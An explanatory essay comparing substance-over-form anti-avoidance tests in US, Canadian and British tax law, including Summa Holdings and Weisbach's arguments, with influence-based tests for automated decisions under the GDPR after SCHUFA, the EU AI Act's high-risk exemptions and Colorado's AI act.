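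Disclosure rules can be challenged in court. A federal judge in Texas struck down the IRS's decision to label some microcaptives "listed transactions", a category for known avoidance schemes. The judge let the agency keep requiring disclosure of others as "transactions of interest", a category for arrangements it only suspects of avoidance. A manufacturer, its insurer and a microcaptive manager appealed in May 2026, and the government appealed the part that struck down the "listed transactions" label, according to Mealey's' *IRS Cross-Appeals Ruling That Vacated Microcaptive Listed Transaction Rule* (2026).

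A company can reduce its uncertainty about a planned transaction by asking the tax authority for an advance ruling, a written statement of how the law applies. It can rely on the ruling if the facts it gave were accurate and it carries out the plan as described. Canada's tax agency will rule, for a fee, on whether the country's general anti-avoidance rule applies. The IRS ordinarily won't rule on whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant to a transaction, and HMRC doesn't offer formal clearance under the British rule. American taxpayers face the strictest penalty rules and usually have no official way to find out in advance whether the doctrine covers their plans. British taxpayers have less need of a ruling because the double reasonableness test already protects any plan that sensible people could disagree about.

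## Objections to substance tests and the replies to them

The American, Canadian and British rules are substance tests, which look at what an arrangement does and disregard its legal form. Critics have attacked such tests for as long as judges have applied them. Some critics speak for people who want to pay less tax, but some of the most damaging criticism comes from scholars who dislike tax avoidance and doubt that substance tests reduce it.

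### Whether anything lies behind the legal form

A substance test compares what people call a transaction with what it really is. But corporations, dividends and retirement accounts exist only because the law created them. If a thing consists entirely of its legal form, a judge has nothing else to compare that form with. On this argument, a judge who rejects a form in the name of substance merely prefers a different form, usually one that is taxed more heavily.

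The law professor Joseph Isenbergh gave a well-known illustration in 1982, which the Sixth Circuit quoted in *Summa Holdings Inc. v. Commissioner* (2017). If the government subsidizes cows, someone who claims the subsidy for a dog gets nothing, because the statute doesn't cover dogs. But rich people with no other use for cows may also buy them to collect the subsidy. Isenbergh pointed out that saying the statute doesn't mean this either is a quite different objection, because these people do own cows.

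One answer is that many words in tax law refer to facts outside the law. Suppose a founder gives a daughter shares worth $1 million, which cost the founder almost nothing, on condition that she pays the $200,000 gift tax. The founder owed that tax, so her payment leaves the founder $200,000 better off. In a similar case in 1982, the US Supreme Court held that the donor had income, although the parties had called the whole transaction a gift.

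Isenbergh's example also leaves out a harder case. Suppose an inspector counts cows on June 30, and a farmer buys 50 cows from a neighbour on June 29 and sells them back on July 1 at the same price. The animals are cows, and the farmer holds legal title to them on June 30. Whether the farmer should get the subsidy depends on whether "owner" in this statute means anyone with title on one day or someone who keeps cattle. A judge can decide that without a theory of ownership. Evelyn Gregory's six-day company raised the same kind of question.

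The tax scholars Daniel Shaviro and David Weisbach largely conceded the philosophical point. In a 2002 article quoted in *Economics and Economic Substance*, they wrote that the doctrines don't aim at logical precision and are only rough devices for identifying harmful transactions. That is a good answer to Isenbergh, but it strengthens the next objection, because the results of a rough device are hard to predict.

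### Notice

People should be able to find out what the law requires before they act, but the reach of a substance test is unclear until a court applies it. A taxpayer who loses under such a test therefore pays a tax, and perhaps a penalty, that nobody could have been sure of at the time of the deal. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, supported action against avoidance in general but complained of the "deliberate uncertainty" of the British rule, according to Taxation's *Rule of tax law "at risk"* (2015).

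Prebble and Prebble (2010), in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach...*, test this complaint against the rule of law. They begin with the jurist A. V. Dicey, who took it to mean the supremacy of regular law over arbitrary power. Later theorists added further requirements, including certainty. In a later chapter, Prebble and Prebble accept that general anti-avoidance rules violate certainty, because nobody can define their scope well, but argue that the nature of avoidance justifies the departure.

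A general rule against exploiting boundaries can't have an exact boundary, because planners would then know how far they could go. If such a rule covered only companies that lasted less than a year, advisers would sell companies that lasted 366 days.

The uncertainty also affects some claimants more than others. A farmer who has kept cows for twenty years has no reason to wonder about the subsidy, while one who buys 50 cows for two days knows that the claim is risky. But the second farmer still doesn't know exactly what the test allows. Higher courts reversed lower courts or tribunals in most of the famous avoidance cases, so even specialists with all the facts could not predict the result.

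How much the uncertainty matters depends on what happens to people who guess wrong. *Designing a General Anti-Abuse Rule* argues that a modern tax system needs such a rule because specific legislation won't catch every abuse, but that the rule needs safeguards and should not be used to rewrite the tax system. Canada's advance rulings and Britain's double reasonableness test are two such safeguards. The American approach is the hardest to defend on grounds of notice, because it combines a strict penalty with no good-faith defence and usually no advance ruling.

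### Summa Holdings and the charge that courts rewrite statutes

A legislature decides what to tax through the wording of its statutes. If a court taxes a transaction that fits the words of an exemption, it adds a condition that the legislature never enacted. Courts have no authority to do that, however unattractive the transaction. The strongest judicial statement of this view is in the Summa Holdings case, in which a family used one tax break to get around the limits on another.

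Congress created the domestic international sales corporation, or DISC, in 1971 to encourage exports. An exporter can pay a DISC a commission of up to 4% of its gross export receipts or half of its net export income. The DISC pays no corporate income tax on the commission and doesn't have to do any work for it. A Roth IRA is a retirement account that people fund with money they have already paid tax on. The money grows tax-free, and savers owe nothing when they withdraw it in retirement. Congress limited contributions. In 2008 the limit was $5,000 a year, and a single person who earned more than $116,000 could contribute nothing.

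The Benenson family controlled Summa Holdings, the parent of a group of manufacturers. In January 2002 the two sons each put $3,500 into a new Roth IRA. Each account paid $1,500 for half the shares in a new DISC, then sold them the same day to a second new company, JC Holding, in which each account took a half share. Summa paid commissions to the DISC, which passed them on to JC Holding. JC Holding paid 33% income tax and sent the rest to the accounts as dividends. According to the Sixth Circuit, the family moved $5,182,314 from Summa to the accounts in this way between 2002 and 2008. In 2008, when both sons earned too much to contribute anything, the accounts received $1,477,028.

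The IRS treated the commissions as dividends to Summa's main shareholders, followed by contributions to the sons' accounts. It calculated an excess contribution of $1,119,503 to each account, which was subject to a 6% tax of about $67,000 for that year. The Tax Court agreed with the IRS.

The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. Judge Sutton accepted that courts should look at economic reality when they apply words such as "income" or "debt". But Congress had designed DISCs to be "all form and no substance", so a lack of substance could not count against the family. The IRS wanted a wider power. If a taxpayer could reach the same result in two ways and chose the one with less tax, the IRS wanted to tax them as if they had chosen the other. Sutton saw no reason to treat the higher-tax option as the real one, since each involved two simple steps. He accepted that Congress may not have foreseen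 the plan, but thought Congress should be the one to fix it.

He also called the power a one-way street, because the IRS had never, to the judges' knowledge, used it to lower anybody's tax. Levmore notes in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* that Weisbach had emphasized this feature of anti-abuse rules in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). It is less unfair than it sounds, because taxpayers, not the government, choose the form of their transactions, and a taxpayer whose form would lead to too much tax can usually pick another.

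Other appeals courts reached the same result. The sons won two to one in the First Circuit's *Benenson v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2018), where the majority wrote that the doctrine "is not a smell test". The parents won in the Second Circuit's *Benenson v. Commissioner* (2018). Another family won in the Ninth Circuit's *Mazzei v. CIR* (2021) with a similar plan that used a different kind of export company. The full Tax Court had ruled for the IRS in that case, over four dissents.

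Judge Lynch's dissent in the First Circuit case is the fullest reply. Congress gave DISCs their privileges to let exporters defer corporate tax. The Benensons deferred none, because the money passed straight through the DISC and JC Holding paid corporate tax on it. In Lynch's view, the family used a DISC only to avoid the substance doctrine. If they had used an ordinary company, the courts would have sided with the IRS, as the Tax Court had done in earlier cases. Lynch added that the doctrine was already decades old when Congress created DISCs, so Congress's silence about plans like this one did not amount to permission.

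Both sides in the First Circuit relied on the purpose of the law, but they looked at different provisions. The majority considered the DISC and the Roth IRA, each of which exists to reduce tax. Lynch considered the contribution limits, which the plan had made meaningless. Two people within the income limit could together have contributed $10,000 in 2008, and these accounts received almost 150 times as much. On that comparison, Lynch's argument is stronger. However, Congress never limited how fast investments inside an account could grow, and the family's shares were an investment. The weakest part of the plan was probably the $3,000 price for shares that went on to pay millions. The IRS never challenged that price, and doing so would not have required a general doctrine.

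In *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, Choi (2023) doubts that purpose can settle such cases, because both tax shelters and some strategies that everybody accepts produce benefits beyond the purpose of the provisions they use. Choi proposes that when purpose doesn't settle a case, judges should either make explicit policy judgments or apply fixed rules of interpretation. Zelenak (2023) would instead have judges decide each case on a close reading of its facts and law, and draw general principles from the results. Zelenak's method works well for schemes that courts have seen many times, but it offers little guidance to the first taxpayer who tries a new one.

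### Business purpose on paper

In 1991 the British scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan wrote about "creative compliance", meaning the use of the law's own forms to escape its control without breaking it. Broad tests of substance are a natural response, but they can become formal rules too. A judge can apply a broad test only by looking at evidence, and advisers soon learn which evidence judges accept. Once advisers can produce that evidence on demand, the test becomes another formal requirement that takes more paperwork to meet.

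Promoters can design schemes to pass the American economic substance test, which compares expected profit with the tax saved. If courts came to accept a profit of 10% of the tax saving, a scheme that saves $1 million would need an expected profit of $100,000. Its promoter could have the client hold $2.5 million of government bonds at 4% for a year inside the scheme, which would earn exactly that amount. The part of the scheme that saves the tax would stay the same, and the client might have bought the bonds anyway.

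A judge can respond by counting only the profit the client would not have made without the scheme, which here is nothing. The promoter would then need a real venture with a real chance of loss, and some clients would decide the saving was no longer worth it. The House of Lords did something similar when it ignored the small risk built into the Scottish Provident options.

A motive is easier to fake than a profit. An adviser can write a memo about "simplifying the group structure" in an hour. But if nobody in the company believes the memo, it is a false statement, and the plan starts to look like evasion. *Investigating legal consciousness through the technical work of elite lawyers* cites McBarnet and Whelan among scholars who stress how hard it is to separate avoidance from evasion. Emails often help courts do so, as Sunil Patel's did.

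These replies don't fully answer the objection. Taxpayers and officials both want certainty, so they ask for guidance, and guidance tends to turn into a checklist. Bank wrote *Codifying Judicial Doctrines* when Congress was considering whether to add the economic substance doctrine to the tax code, and its subtitle is a question about whether the only cure for rules is more rules. A test is likely to last longer if it depends mainly on results, which are hard to fake, and uses stated reasons only as supporting evidence.

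### Deterrence and the price of advice

When the British government published draft clauses for its rule against abusive tax avoidance, the tax lawyer Neal Todd warned that the rule must not deter the "middle ground" of sensible planning (Towler, *HMRC abusive tax avoidance rule 'at odds with rule of law'*). A vague test discourages harmless conduct, because cautious people who can't tell what is allowed will give up some plans that the legislature was happy to permit. It also favours wealthier people, who can pay a lawyer to tell them how far they may go.

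A small calculation supports part of this. Suppose a couple has a reasonable plan that would save $100,000, and they disclose it. If a court has a 15% chance of rejecting it with a penalty of 20%, their average gain is

0.85 × $100,000 − 0.15 × $20,000 = $82,000.

Another taxpayer hides a scheme that would certainly fail if the tax authority examined it, but the chance of an examination is only 10%. With a 40% penalty, the average gain is

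0.90 × $100,000 − 0.10 × $40,000 = $86,000.

Before fees and interest, the abusive scheme comes out ahead. The couple might also abandon their plan because they can't afford to lose $120,000, whereas a richer gambler would carry on. A substance test therefore deters the wrong people unless the authority can find the hidden schemes, which is why disclosure rules exist.

Weisbach replies more bluntly to worries about deterrence, arguing that tax planning is "almost always positively bad for society". Suppose someone pays an adviser $30,000 to save $100,000 in tax. The government must collect the missing $100,000 from other people, so the country as a whole gains nothing and loses $30,000 worth of skilled work. If an uncertain rule deters the client, society loses little, because the client can usually go ahead with the underlying business and pay the ordinary tax. *Creating Failures*, which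 quotes him, adds that he leaves room for some legitimate planning without saying exactly what it includes. The exception matters most where the legislature offers a tax break to encourage something, as it did with exports, because deterring people from claiming the break defeats its purpose.

Literal rules also favour people with good advice. Sutton himself noted that the Benensons had the "time and patience (and money)" to find their plan. An employee with no family export company could not have used it. But some literal readings help a wider group. *The Front Door Opens Wide for the Backdoor Roth IRA* argues that the Sixth Circuit's reasoning also allows people who earn too much to contribute directly to a Roth IRA to take a simple alternative route, contributing to a traditional account and then converting it to a Roth.

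Software may soon make advice cheaper. In *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, Lawsky (2024) considers what would happen if legislators or others translated tax statutes into a formal language. People with less tax knowledge might then be able to design and defend their own abusive shelters. That would spread the benefits of avoidance more evenly but cost the government more, and Lawsky thinks it could force changes in how the law treats shelters.

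### Why rules without a backstop keep growing

The main defence of substance tests starts from Kaplow's point that a rule is worth writing when people will apply it often, so legislators should write careful rules for common transactions and spend little effort on rare ones. In *Formalism in the Tax Law*, Weisbach argued that this advice fails in taxation, because a rare transaction becomes common once people discover that the law taxes it too lightly.

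Suppose five people a year happen to make an odd kind of exchange and each pay $10,000 too little tax on it. The government loses $50,000 a year, and legislators can sensibly ignore this. If advisers then sell the exchange to 5,000 clients, the loss is $50 million. Legislators add a clause to stop it, but advisers look for the next odd transaction at the edges of that clause. After a few decades the law contains hundreds of clauses about deals that nobody would make except to save tax, and ordinary taxpayers have to check whether any of them apply.

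A general anti-avoidance rule lets legislators keep the original rule short, because courts can deal with unusual transactions. Levmore identifies this possible link between standards and simplicity as one of the article's main ideas. The link is surprising because standards are usually less predictable than rules. But most taxpayers may find a short rule with a vague exception easier to follow than a long rule, as long as they never come near the exception.

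British experience offers some support for Weisbach's theory. According to *The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule in tax*, the tax scholar Judith Freedman argued that tax legislation became more complicated after the courts cut back the *Ramsay* doctrine. Parliament added many targeted anti-avoidance rules, each meant to close a gap in one piece of legislation. This is one country's history, though, and other factors also made the tax code longer.

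The sugar duty is a counterexample to Weisbach's argument, since Congress repaired the duty with a single change. His argument applies best where avoiders have many possible ways around each repair.

### Where to draw a line

A tax has to stop somewhere, and similar things will always fall on either side of the line. In another 1999 article, *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, Weisbach proposed judging a line by its effects on behaviour. A line between close substitutes, which people can easily use in place of each other, is inefficient because many people will switch from one to the other to avoid the tax.

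Suppose 1,000 people would each owe $100 for buying one product and nothing for buying another. Each person would lose something by switching to the second product, such as convenience or a little quality. The dollar value of that loss is spread evenly across people between zero and some maximum, and a person switches if it is below $100.

| Highest cost of switching | People who switch | Tax lost | Total cost to those who switch |
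|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $200 | 500 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $20 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

As the products become closer substitutes, the government loses more tax. The total burden on those who switch also rises at first, then falls when switching becomes so easy that hardly anyone minds it. By then the tax collects nothing, and the government has to raise the money another way, which imposes its own burden.

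In this framework, a judge facing an unfamiliar transaction would consider which familiar one it replaces and tax it the same way. Ford's vans with disposable seats were an almost perfect substitute for vans without seats, so grouping them with passenger cars would have protected nothing. Weisbach's account also avoids Isenbergh's difficulty, because the judge needs to know only what people would otherwise have bought or done, not what the van or the transaction really is.

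Drawing legal lines by their efficiency requires facts that judges often lack. Nobody can say exactly how many buyers would switch between two financial products if the tax on one rose, and a court hears from only one taxpayer at a time. Legislators with a team of economists are better placed to use the method, but even they usually have to guess. Efficiency also isn't the only reason to draw a line in a particular place. In *Cottage Savings*, the Supreme Court put more weight on keeping the rule simple to administer.

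### Frictions

A formal line between two similar things can still work if something other than the law makes it hard to cross. Tax lawyers call such obstacles frictions. Schizer's *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning* (2001) compares two provisions of the US tax code that taxpayers could, in theory, avoid by the same method.

People who own shares that have risen in value can use a derivative (a contract whose value depends on another asset) to lock in the gain without selling. Section 1259 taxes them as if they had sold if the contract removes nearly all the risk. Other people use a derivative to get the returns of something like a hedge fund, hoping to pay the lower tax rate on long-term gains. Section 1260 limits that advantage if the contract gives them nearly all of the fund's gains and losses.

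To escape either section, a taxpayer needs a contract that slightly changes the economic return. For instance, an owner of shares worth $100 could give up only the gains above $110 and the losses below $90. Schizer reports that taxpayers commonly use this strategy for section 1259 but rarely for section 1260, because securities dealers can't supply the contract needed to avoid section 1260. A dealer who sells such a contract on listed shares can protect itself by trading the shares from day to day, but it generally can't trade hedge fund interests that way. Schizer concludes that tax law doesn't have to block a transaction that a friction already blocks.

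But frictions sometimes only redirect people to another route. In *Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging*, Gentry and Schizer studied 61 public offerings between 1993 and 2001 in which shareholders hedged by issuing securities that could be exchanged for their shares. The offerings raised $24 billion, an average of about $390 million each. Gentry and Schizer found that this method could be expensive for reasons other than tax, which they used to explain why taxpayers often preferred private contracts with derivatives dealers. A friction in the public market does little for the government if the private market offers much the same hedge.

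Trust can also remove a friction. Raskolnikov, a tax scholar at Columbia University, describes how parties rely on tacit understandings instead of written agreements. Suppose a rule gives a tax benefit only to an investor who bears some risk of loss. The investor can meet this condition on paper while both sides know that the bank will cover any loss, because it wants the investor's business next year. The Duke of Westminster similarly relied on his gardener not to claim full wages on top of the annual payments. Formal conditions that depend on risk are therefore weaker among relatives, business partners and old clients than among strangers.

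A legislator who relies on a friction needs one that is large compared with the tax at stake. In the table above, raising the highest cost of switching from $20 to $100 wouldn't stop anyone from switching and would only make them waste more. Raising it from $100 to $1,000 would keep 900 of the 1,000 people on the taxed side. The friction also needs to avoid burdening people who never meant to avoid the tax.

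### When to rely on form and when on substance

A formal test tends to do better when faking compliance would cost more than the benefit is worth. It works best when it measures features that buyers or business partners also care about, such as the sugar content that set the price of sugar after 1883. Formal tests also have the advantage when mistakes do little harm, as when a taxpayer can change only the year of a deduction, and when officials must handle very large numbers of small cases in which nobody has an adviser. A legislature that can quickly replace a failed test with a better one has less need for a general doctrine.

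Substance tests work better than formal ones when people can change the form at almost no cost and keep the result, and when each fix to a formal rule would create another loophole. They also need evidence that a court can examine, such as where the money ended up or what the parties did afterwards. If an authority sees only the documents people choose to file, a substance test may catch those who disclosed an arguable plan and miss those who hid a bad one. A formal test would then be fairer, even if it caught no more avoiders.

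Most tax systems combine formal rules for ordinary transactions with a substance test for unusual ones. This works best if the substance test applies only to arrangements made to get a tax benefit, so that most people can rely on the wording of the rules. It works less well if unusual arrangements become normal, because courts then have to apply a vague test to thousands of routine cases. Developers can easily change the form of a software output, so the success of a similar combination in AI law would depend on how many of them did.

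## AI rules that ask how much an output influences a decision

Some laws already apply to software because of its effect on decisions. Under an influence test, a vendor gains nothing by changing the form of an output if the decisions stay the same. New York City's rule includes a weak influence test, which asks whether a score outweighs every other criterion. EU data protection law, the EU's AI Act and Colorado's new act also have influence tests, but they rely on different evidence. In a data protection case about credit scores, the EU's highest court looked at what lenders do with a score. The AI Act depends mainly on what the provider intends its system to do, and Colorado's act on how the deployer uses the output.

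### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the estimates to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her and delete the entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

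Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If SCHUFA was right that only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA owed OQ nothing under that article. The lender might also have avoided Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal.

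In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the judges held that a credit score is itself a decision under the GDPR when the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, calculated its scores automatically. The scores also affected people significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to people with low scores.

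The judges also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 even though its calculation largely settled the result. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or get one from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The judges did not suggest that SCHUFA had arranged its business to avoid the law, so their reading, unlike the general anti-avoidance rules in tax law, doesn't require evidence of motive.

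As a result, a credit agency may create such a score only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or a law authorizes it and protects the people concerned. The law must give them at least the right to have a person intervene, to give their point of view and to challenge the result.

The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had already doubted that German law met these conditions, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. In February 2024 the German government proposed a new provision on scoring, but its coalition collapsed that November and the bill lapsed. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles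 behind such a result, and that a formula alone isn't enough. OQ had asked SCHUFA for much the same kind of explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court of Justice took the phrase "draws strongly" from the German court's question and set no threshold. If a bank refuses 147 of the 150 loan applicants who fall below its cut-off, or 98%, that is surely "almost all". If its staff approved 20 of the 150, the refusal rate would be 87%, and it is unclear whether the bank would still be drawing strongly on the score. The same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank and mere information when it goes to another. To tell which, SCHUFA would have to know how each bank uses its scores.

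A high refusal rate among low scorers is also weaker evidence of a score's influence in hiring than in lending. An employer with 1,000 applicants and 20 interview places turns away 98% of applicants, so about 98% of low scorers would be rejected even if no recruiter looked at the scores. A rejected applicant would have to show that high scorers did much better, and only the employer has those figures.

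It is uncertain how far the ruling reaches beyond credit agencies. Hiring vendors usually process applications on an employer's instructions, so the employer can ask the vendor for an explanation, and the gap in legal protection that worried the judges is smaller. But their broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on that gap. The GDPR's preamble also gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. A court could reasonably extend the ruling to an employer that interviews the applicants its software favours.

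### The AI Act's exemptions for minor tasks

A provider has to classify its system under the AI Act before selling it, when there are no decisions to examine yet. An annex to the act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit and access to education. A system intended for one of these uses is normally "high-risk", which means that the provider must manage its risks and design it for human oversight, among other duties. Article 6(3) lets the provider take a system out of this category if it is intended only for one of four kinds of task:

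1. A narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
2. Improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as pointing out contradictions in a finished decision.
3. Detecting patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
4. Preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim.

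These systems are exempt because they typically don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The most detailed explanation is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, and took comments until June 23, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the examples may change, and the guidelines won't bind the courts.

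The Commission says that a system needs to meet only one condition to be exempt, with no separate assessment of whether it is risky. It also says that providers must interpret the conditions narrowly, keeping in mind that an exempt system shouldn't materially influence the outcome. Its recruitment examples suggest that exemption actually depends on whether the software evaluates people.

One exempt tool checks whether applicants belong to a professional body, such as a bar association, and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". For a lawyer, "not confirmed" could end the application, so this flag may influence the outcome more than many scores. The Commission exempts the tool because it reports a fact and staff handle any problem it finds. A system that marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" is unlikely to qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, even if an official reads all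 of them.

The distinction is harder to apply to searches. The draft exempts software that organizes the contents of CVs in a database for recruiters to search. It treats as high-risk a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience and technical skills, finds matching profiles online and in an agency's database, and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who typed the same criteria into the exempt database might get much the same names. The Commission presumably distinguishes a person searching from software selecting, but when a person uses a search engine that interprets CVs, the software does some of the selecting.

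### Profiling overrides the exemptions

For hiring software, an exception to Article 6(3) matters more than the four exemptions. A system for one of the listed uses is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Estimating who will do well in a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement.

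The profiling exception depends on what the software does with the data, not on what it displays. A vendor that hides a suitability score behind a flag, a list or a paragraph still profiles the applicants. The exception also covers systems with little or no effect on the person concerned. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for departures from an employer's past hiring patterns could qualify under the third exemption, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters who conduct the interviews. A similar tool that uses anonymized records of completed decisions keeps the exemption.

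### Human reviewers and divided systems

Adding the token human review described earlier wouldn't take a system out of the high-risk category. According to the Commission, a reviewer doesn't change a system's purpose, and a provider can't cite human oversight as a reason to avoid the category because high-risk systems already require it. Human involvement can only help to show that the software's own task is minor.

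The Commission also addresses systems that providers divide into parts. Suppose one module extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job advertisement and a third puts the files in order. The extraction module might be exempt on its own. But if the modules' joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as one system and withdraws the exemption from each part. The same applies to AI agents that work together. A module can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed outputs that materially influence individual cases. The lookup program described earlier, which retrieves scores calculated overnight, would be unlikely to qualify.

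### Self-assessment and the EU register

The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must record its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, kept both duties but removed the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available from the register entry. A rejected applicant can still find out that a provider claims to sell a preparatory tool, but not why the provider thinks so. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, order the provider to comply and fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the high-risk rules.

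Even a shortened register entry gives outsiders more information than New York City's law does, since an employer there that considers itself exempt publishes nothing. But the register includes only exempt systems that fall within a listed use, so a provider that believes its system is outside the list has nothing to register. The Commission says that software displaying an applicant's unaltered employment history may be outside the list, whereas software that organizes CVs is inside it and exempt. These products are so similar that a vendor could probably describe CV-organizing software as display software and stay off the register.

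The high-risk rules for hiring software apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. They generally won't apply to a system whose type and model was already on the market by then, unless its design changes significantly. A vendor that sells the first copy of a scoring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amending law doesn't settle whether replacing a score with a flag would count as a significant change, so a vendor might do better to keep an old score than to replace it with a flag to avoid the rules.

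### Colorado's test of material influence

The Colorado act applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and education. Its list of outputs is open-ended, so coverage depends mainly on whether the deployer uses the system to "materially influence" a decision.

The Colorado General Assembly defined an output's influence on a decision in two parts. The output must be a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

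The second part has two plausible readings. A lawyer for a rejected applicant could argue that ranking is a listed way of affecting an outcome, so any ranking that a recruiter takes seriously is enough. The employer could reply that the ranking must have changed who got the job. The first reading better fits the wording, which also seems to cover a change in how someone decides. It is also easier to apply, since nobody can rerun a hiring round without the software to see who would have got the job.

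The New York employer that needed no audit because its score and its interview each counted for 40% would be covered in Colorado, where a factor can matter without being the largest. A much lower weight is harder to judge. If the same employer cut the score's weight to 5% and kept the two-to-one ratio between interview and experience, the score would still change about two of the 20 hires, assuming the same spread of marks. That matters to the two people who would otherwise have been hired, but an employer could argue that 5% is de minimis, and the act gives no figure.

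### Two exemptions for summaries

The act contains two exemptions for software that summarizes information. The first, described earlier, applies only if the system produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome. Under the second, a tool that an individual uses solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review isn't "automated decision-making technology", however much it influences the decision.

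Read broadly, the unconditional exemption makes the conditional one almost redundant, because a vendor whose summaries swayed every hiring decision could rely on the exemption that doesn't mention influence. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless, as the US Supreme Court did in *Cottage Savings*, and a Colorado judge would have several ways to do so here. The word "solely" could exclude a tool that also grades people. "Used by an individual" could limit the unconditional exemption to cases like a worker asking a chatbot to shorten a document, and exclude an employer that runs every application through a system. The exemption's closing words, "human review of administrative processing", also don't naturally describe choosing whom to interview, but the "of" may be a mistake for "or", in which case this last argument fails.

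Another exemption covers chatbots that give consumers information or recommendations. It applies if nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits using it for them. The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter about such policies. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't help a provider whose examples or sales material promote those uses. The provider must describe the limits clearly and consistently in all its documents.

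Colorado's attorney general could settle some of these questions. By January 1, 2027, the attorney general must adopt rules on what deployers tell people after an unfavourable decision and on the right to correction and human review. The attorney general may also adopt rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions, examples and objective indicators. It would remove much of the doubt if the rules presumed that a ranking influences decisions whenever recruiters see it before they read the files.

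The two compulsory powers took effect when the governor signed the act, but the optional one apparently did not. The list of provisions with immediate effect instead includes the next subsection, which is about adding parties to a lawsuit. This looks like a numbering error, but taken literally it means that the act gave the attorney general no power to clarify its main test before it begins to apply.

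### The five recruiting products under each test

The table applies the three tests to the products built from one hidden score in the earlier hiring example. It assumes that an outside vendor supplies the software, that the recruiter interviews the 200 people the software favours, and that the courts extend the SCHUFA ruling to hiring.

| Product | GDPR after SCHUFA | AI Act, with the draft guidelines | Colorado |
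|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown | Decision | High-risk | Covered |
| Flag on the top 200 | Decision | High-risk | Covered |
| Unmarked sorted list | Probably a decision | High-risk | Covered |
| Five flags | Decision | High-risk | Covered |
| Summary with a warm or neutral tone | Decision if recruiters follow the tone | High-risk | Probably covered, but open to dispute |

The first four products get nearly the same results, as they should under an influence test. The result for the sorted list is slightly less certain under the GDPR because the recruiter could say the list only suggested a reading order. That defence is weak if the recruiter always stops after 200 files. Colorado's definition mentions ranking, and the Commission gives ranking as an example of evaluating candidates.

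The summary is the hardest case. It is high-risk under the AI Act because the model evaluates each applicant before choosing the tone. An inspector who saw only the paragraphs might miss this, but the vendor's technical documents should reveal it. The summary would still be high-risk if the vendor removed the hidden score and asked a language model to describe how well each person suits the job, because the Commission's definition of evaluating candidates includes qualitative judgements. A summary that only shortens a CV would probably be exempt. In Colorado, the vendor would rely on the unconditional exemption, and the counterargument would be that software that grades people through its tone doesn't "solely" summarize.

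The tests' results differ more when the output format stays the same but recruiters use the output differently. The next table compares ways an employer might use the product that shows a score.

| How the employer uses the score | GDPR after SCHUFA | AI Act, with the draft guidelines | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews the top scorers | Decision | High-risk | Covered |
| Gives it 40% of the weight, as in the New York example | Arguable | High-risk | Covered |
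| Gives it 5% of the weight | Probably not a decision | High-risk | Unclear |
| Never looks at it | Not a decision | High-risk | Not covered |

The answer in the AI Act column is the same in every row because the provider classifies the system by its intended purpose and the profiling exception rules out arguments about influence. The vendor therefore knows its duties before the first sale, but those duties apply even when customers ignore the score. The other two tests don't cover those customers or their vendors, but they make coverage depend on facts that the vendor may never see.

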